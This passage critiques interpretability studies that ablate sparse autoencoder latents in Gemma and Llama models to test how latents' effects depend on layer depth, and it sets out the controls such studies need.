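| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 64,000 | 4,000 | 16 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 29,000 | 4,000 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 7,000 | 1,000 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 400 | 100 | 4 | 0.5 |

The last column is rough because the totals are heavily rounded. Still, only one of the four cases suggests that early latents do more damage to each later layer. The total is meaningful because early latents can affect more of the computation, but it is poor evidence for a special kind of early latent.

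Whether effects are totaled or counted layer by layer can change which latent appears to have the larger effect. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) studies a model trained on gene activity in single cells, and counts a latent's significant effects separately for each later layer. Ablating a latent in layer 0 changed about 200 to 215 latents in each of the next five layers, and still changed 58 in layer 17. Ablating one in layer 15 changed 279 latents in layer 16 and 336 in layer 17. The early latent changed more latents in total, with over 1,000 in the first five layers alone, but the late latent changed more in each layer it could reach.

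### Differences between SAE families

The "recovery" column in the table of results gives the share of latents whose token ranks in the top 5, or within twice its original rank, in the same layer's logit lens after the latent is ablated. Cho and colleagues describe Llama Scope's latents as locally redundant because 96 to 98% of them meet this criterion. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, these latents had by far the largest median effect on the final logit.

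The measure could produce this contradiction. A token that falls from rank 60,000 to 100,000 counts as recovered, while one that falls from 3 to 12 doesn't. If a Llama latent writes along an input embedding, the lens may never have ranked its token highly, because the lens uses the unembedding matrix. The high recovery would then come from Llama's separate embedding and unembedding matrices rather than from SAE training.

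Cho and colleagues' abstract contrasts the families "on the same base model", but no model in the study has both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. The study's comparisons within Gemma are fairer. Across 627 tokens for which both families had a latent, BatchTopK latents caused nearly twice as much later disruption as Gemma Scope latents, though recovery was almost equal (67.5% and 65.6%). The number of later layers disrupted matched to within two in 93% of pairs for code and mathematics, compared with 29% for function words. Removing a latent for the "al" in "et al." at layer 22 lowered the token's logit by 0.38 in one family and 2.72 in the other.

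To see whether the selection rule explains the gap, the team compared TopK with JumpReLU, the threshold rule that Gemma Scope uses, in SAEs of equal width at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. Ablation moved the token's rank by an average of 311 places for JumpReLU and 200 for TopK. Because BatchTopK had previously beaten a JumpReLU family, the team concludes that the selection rule alone can't explain the gap. But the average logit drop at the same layer suggests the opposite order, at about 0.04 for JumpReLU at every sparsity level and between 0.036 and 0.152 for TopK. Which rule shows the larger effect therefore depends on the measure, and there is little evidence about what causes the difference.

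### Does alignment explain the effect?

A late latent that points at a token will move that token's logit almost by definition, so Cho and colleagues tried to compare single-token latents with other latents of similar alignment. For each one, they took the five latents whose cosines with the token's embedding were closest to its own:

| SAEs and layer | Single-token latents, mean change in logit | Nearest controls, mean change |
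|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 1 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | −0.012 | +0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | −0.140 | +0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 |

The single-token latents had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine cases. However, even the nearest controls weren't closely matched in cosine. The typical difference was 0.18 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, where single-token latents at layer 1 had a median cosine of 0.65. We would expect much better aligned latents to have a larger effect based on geometry alone.

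Cho and colleagues also made a stricter comparison in Gemma, using 315 controls whose cosines were within 0.02 of the cosine of the single-token latent they were paired with. The controls' median change was almost exactly zero, against −0.003 for the single-token latents. The difference was significant in four of five layers, and the fifth had only 11 such controls. This is better evidence that something besides cosine matters. Its main weakness is that the comparison included all 590 single-token latents, many of which had no close match, so the two groups may still differ in alignment.

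A claim about depth should rest on how the gap between the groups changes across layers. In Gemma, it grows from 0.006 at layer 1 to 0.44 at layer 24. In Llama, it goes from 0.59 to 0.29, then 0.64, then 0.19, with no clear trend.

### Alignment as a predictor at four depths

The link that Noël found between the strength of a latent's direct path to the logits and its ablation effect depends on depth in Gemma-2-2B. Noël measured the strength of that path as

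alignment = √(dᵀCd)

where C is the covariance matrix of the token embeddings. The expression is the standard deviation, over all tokens, of the scores that d adds to the logits. A direction that raises every logit equally scores zero, as it should.

If the direct path is what matters, alignment should predict effects best in the last layers, where few components can intervene. Noël found the opposite:

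| Layer | Blocks remaining | Rank correlation of alignment with effect | Effect three tokens later, relative to the effect at the ablated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.358 | 0.384 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.339 | 0.360 |
| 19 | 6 | 0.031 | 0.078 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.145 | 0.021 |

With 300 latents per layer, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.10, so the small rise at the end could be chance. The drop between the first two layers and the last two is far too large to be chance. Noël checked whether alignment varied less among late latents, which would weaken any correlation, but it varied about as much at all depths, so the drop remains unexplained.

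This doesn't contradict the rising damage in Cho and colleagues' Gemma results. They followed one token's logit for the most aligned latents in each layer, while Noël measured the KL divergence for ordinary latents. Effects on an aligned token can grow with depth while alignment becomes a worse guide to which latents change the output most. But Noël's result does show that geometry doesn't become steadily more informative towards the output.

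The last column of the table shows how far effects spread. An ablation can only reach later tokens through the attention heads that come after it, and at layer 24 only one block remains. Noël wrote down three predictions before running the test. The first was a power law in the number of remaining blocks, fitted to layers 12 and 19. It predicted ratios of 0.760 at layer 5 and 0.003 at layer 24, but the actual ratios were 0.384 and 0.021. The second was that the ratio would be above 0.5 at layer 5 and below 0.02 at layer 24. Both parts were wrong, though the layer 24 ratio missed only narrowly. The third, that the ratio would fall at every step, was correct. Four values would fall in a given order by chance one time in 24, so the decline is clear, but the results give little support to any particular explanation of it.

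### Controls for a claim about depth

Since late effects mostly stay at the ablated token, a study that measures only the next prediction will overstate the relative importance of late layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds the same pattern for whole layers of Llama 3.1 70B, where skipping a layer in the second half changed the current prediction substantially but had very little effect on predictions at future tokens. A depth profile should therefore measure effects at later tokens, and report the KL divergence alongside any single logit.

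Researchers also need to check that the SAEs are comparable across layers. Among the TopK SAEs that Cho and colleagues compared at layer 1, the average logit drop was largest with 25 active latents and smallest with 100. If the SAEs for late layers are sparser than those for early layers, the effect per latent could rise with depth for that reason alone.

Reconstruction quality is harder to match, and Lieberum et al. note that the field has no agreed measure of it. Even "explained variance" has more than one definition. The usual one divides the squared error by the variance of the activations, while He et al. divide it by their squared length. Suppose the activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), equally often, and an SAE always outputs (10, 0), which doesn't distinguish the two inputs. The usual definition gives 0%, but He et al.'s gives 1 − 1/101, or 99%. With their definition, a layer whose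 activations share a large constant part can look well reconstructed even if its SAE misses the differences between inputs.

A single dominant direction can have a similar effect even after one subtracts the average. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in activations but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. It is safer to report the error at each layer with that direction removed.

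The first token in a text often causes such extremes, and excluding it can reverse a conclusion about depth. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares a measure of each model's effective depth with a reference value. Only Gemma-3-12B exceeded the reference, by 17%. When the first token was excluded, or all tokens' vectors were scaled to equal length, its measure was 27 to 42% below the reference.

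A layer's average effect can depend on a handful of latents that happened to enter the sample, so the median should appear next to it. In nine Gemma Scope SAEs that Noël examined, the top 5% of sampled latents accounted for between 36% and 73% of the total effect. Counts of significant layers depend partly on how many latents each layer has, because a layer with 328 latents can reach significance with a much smaller effect than a layer with one.

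To show that alignment matters more at some depths than at others, a study would have to select latents by the same absolute criterion in every layer, measuring alignment with the weight matrix the claim is about. It would compare these latents with less aligned ones that fire at the same positions, removing vectors of similar length in both groups. Then it would test whether the difference between the groups changes with depth, dividing any effect on later layers by the number of remaining layers.
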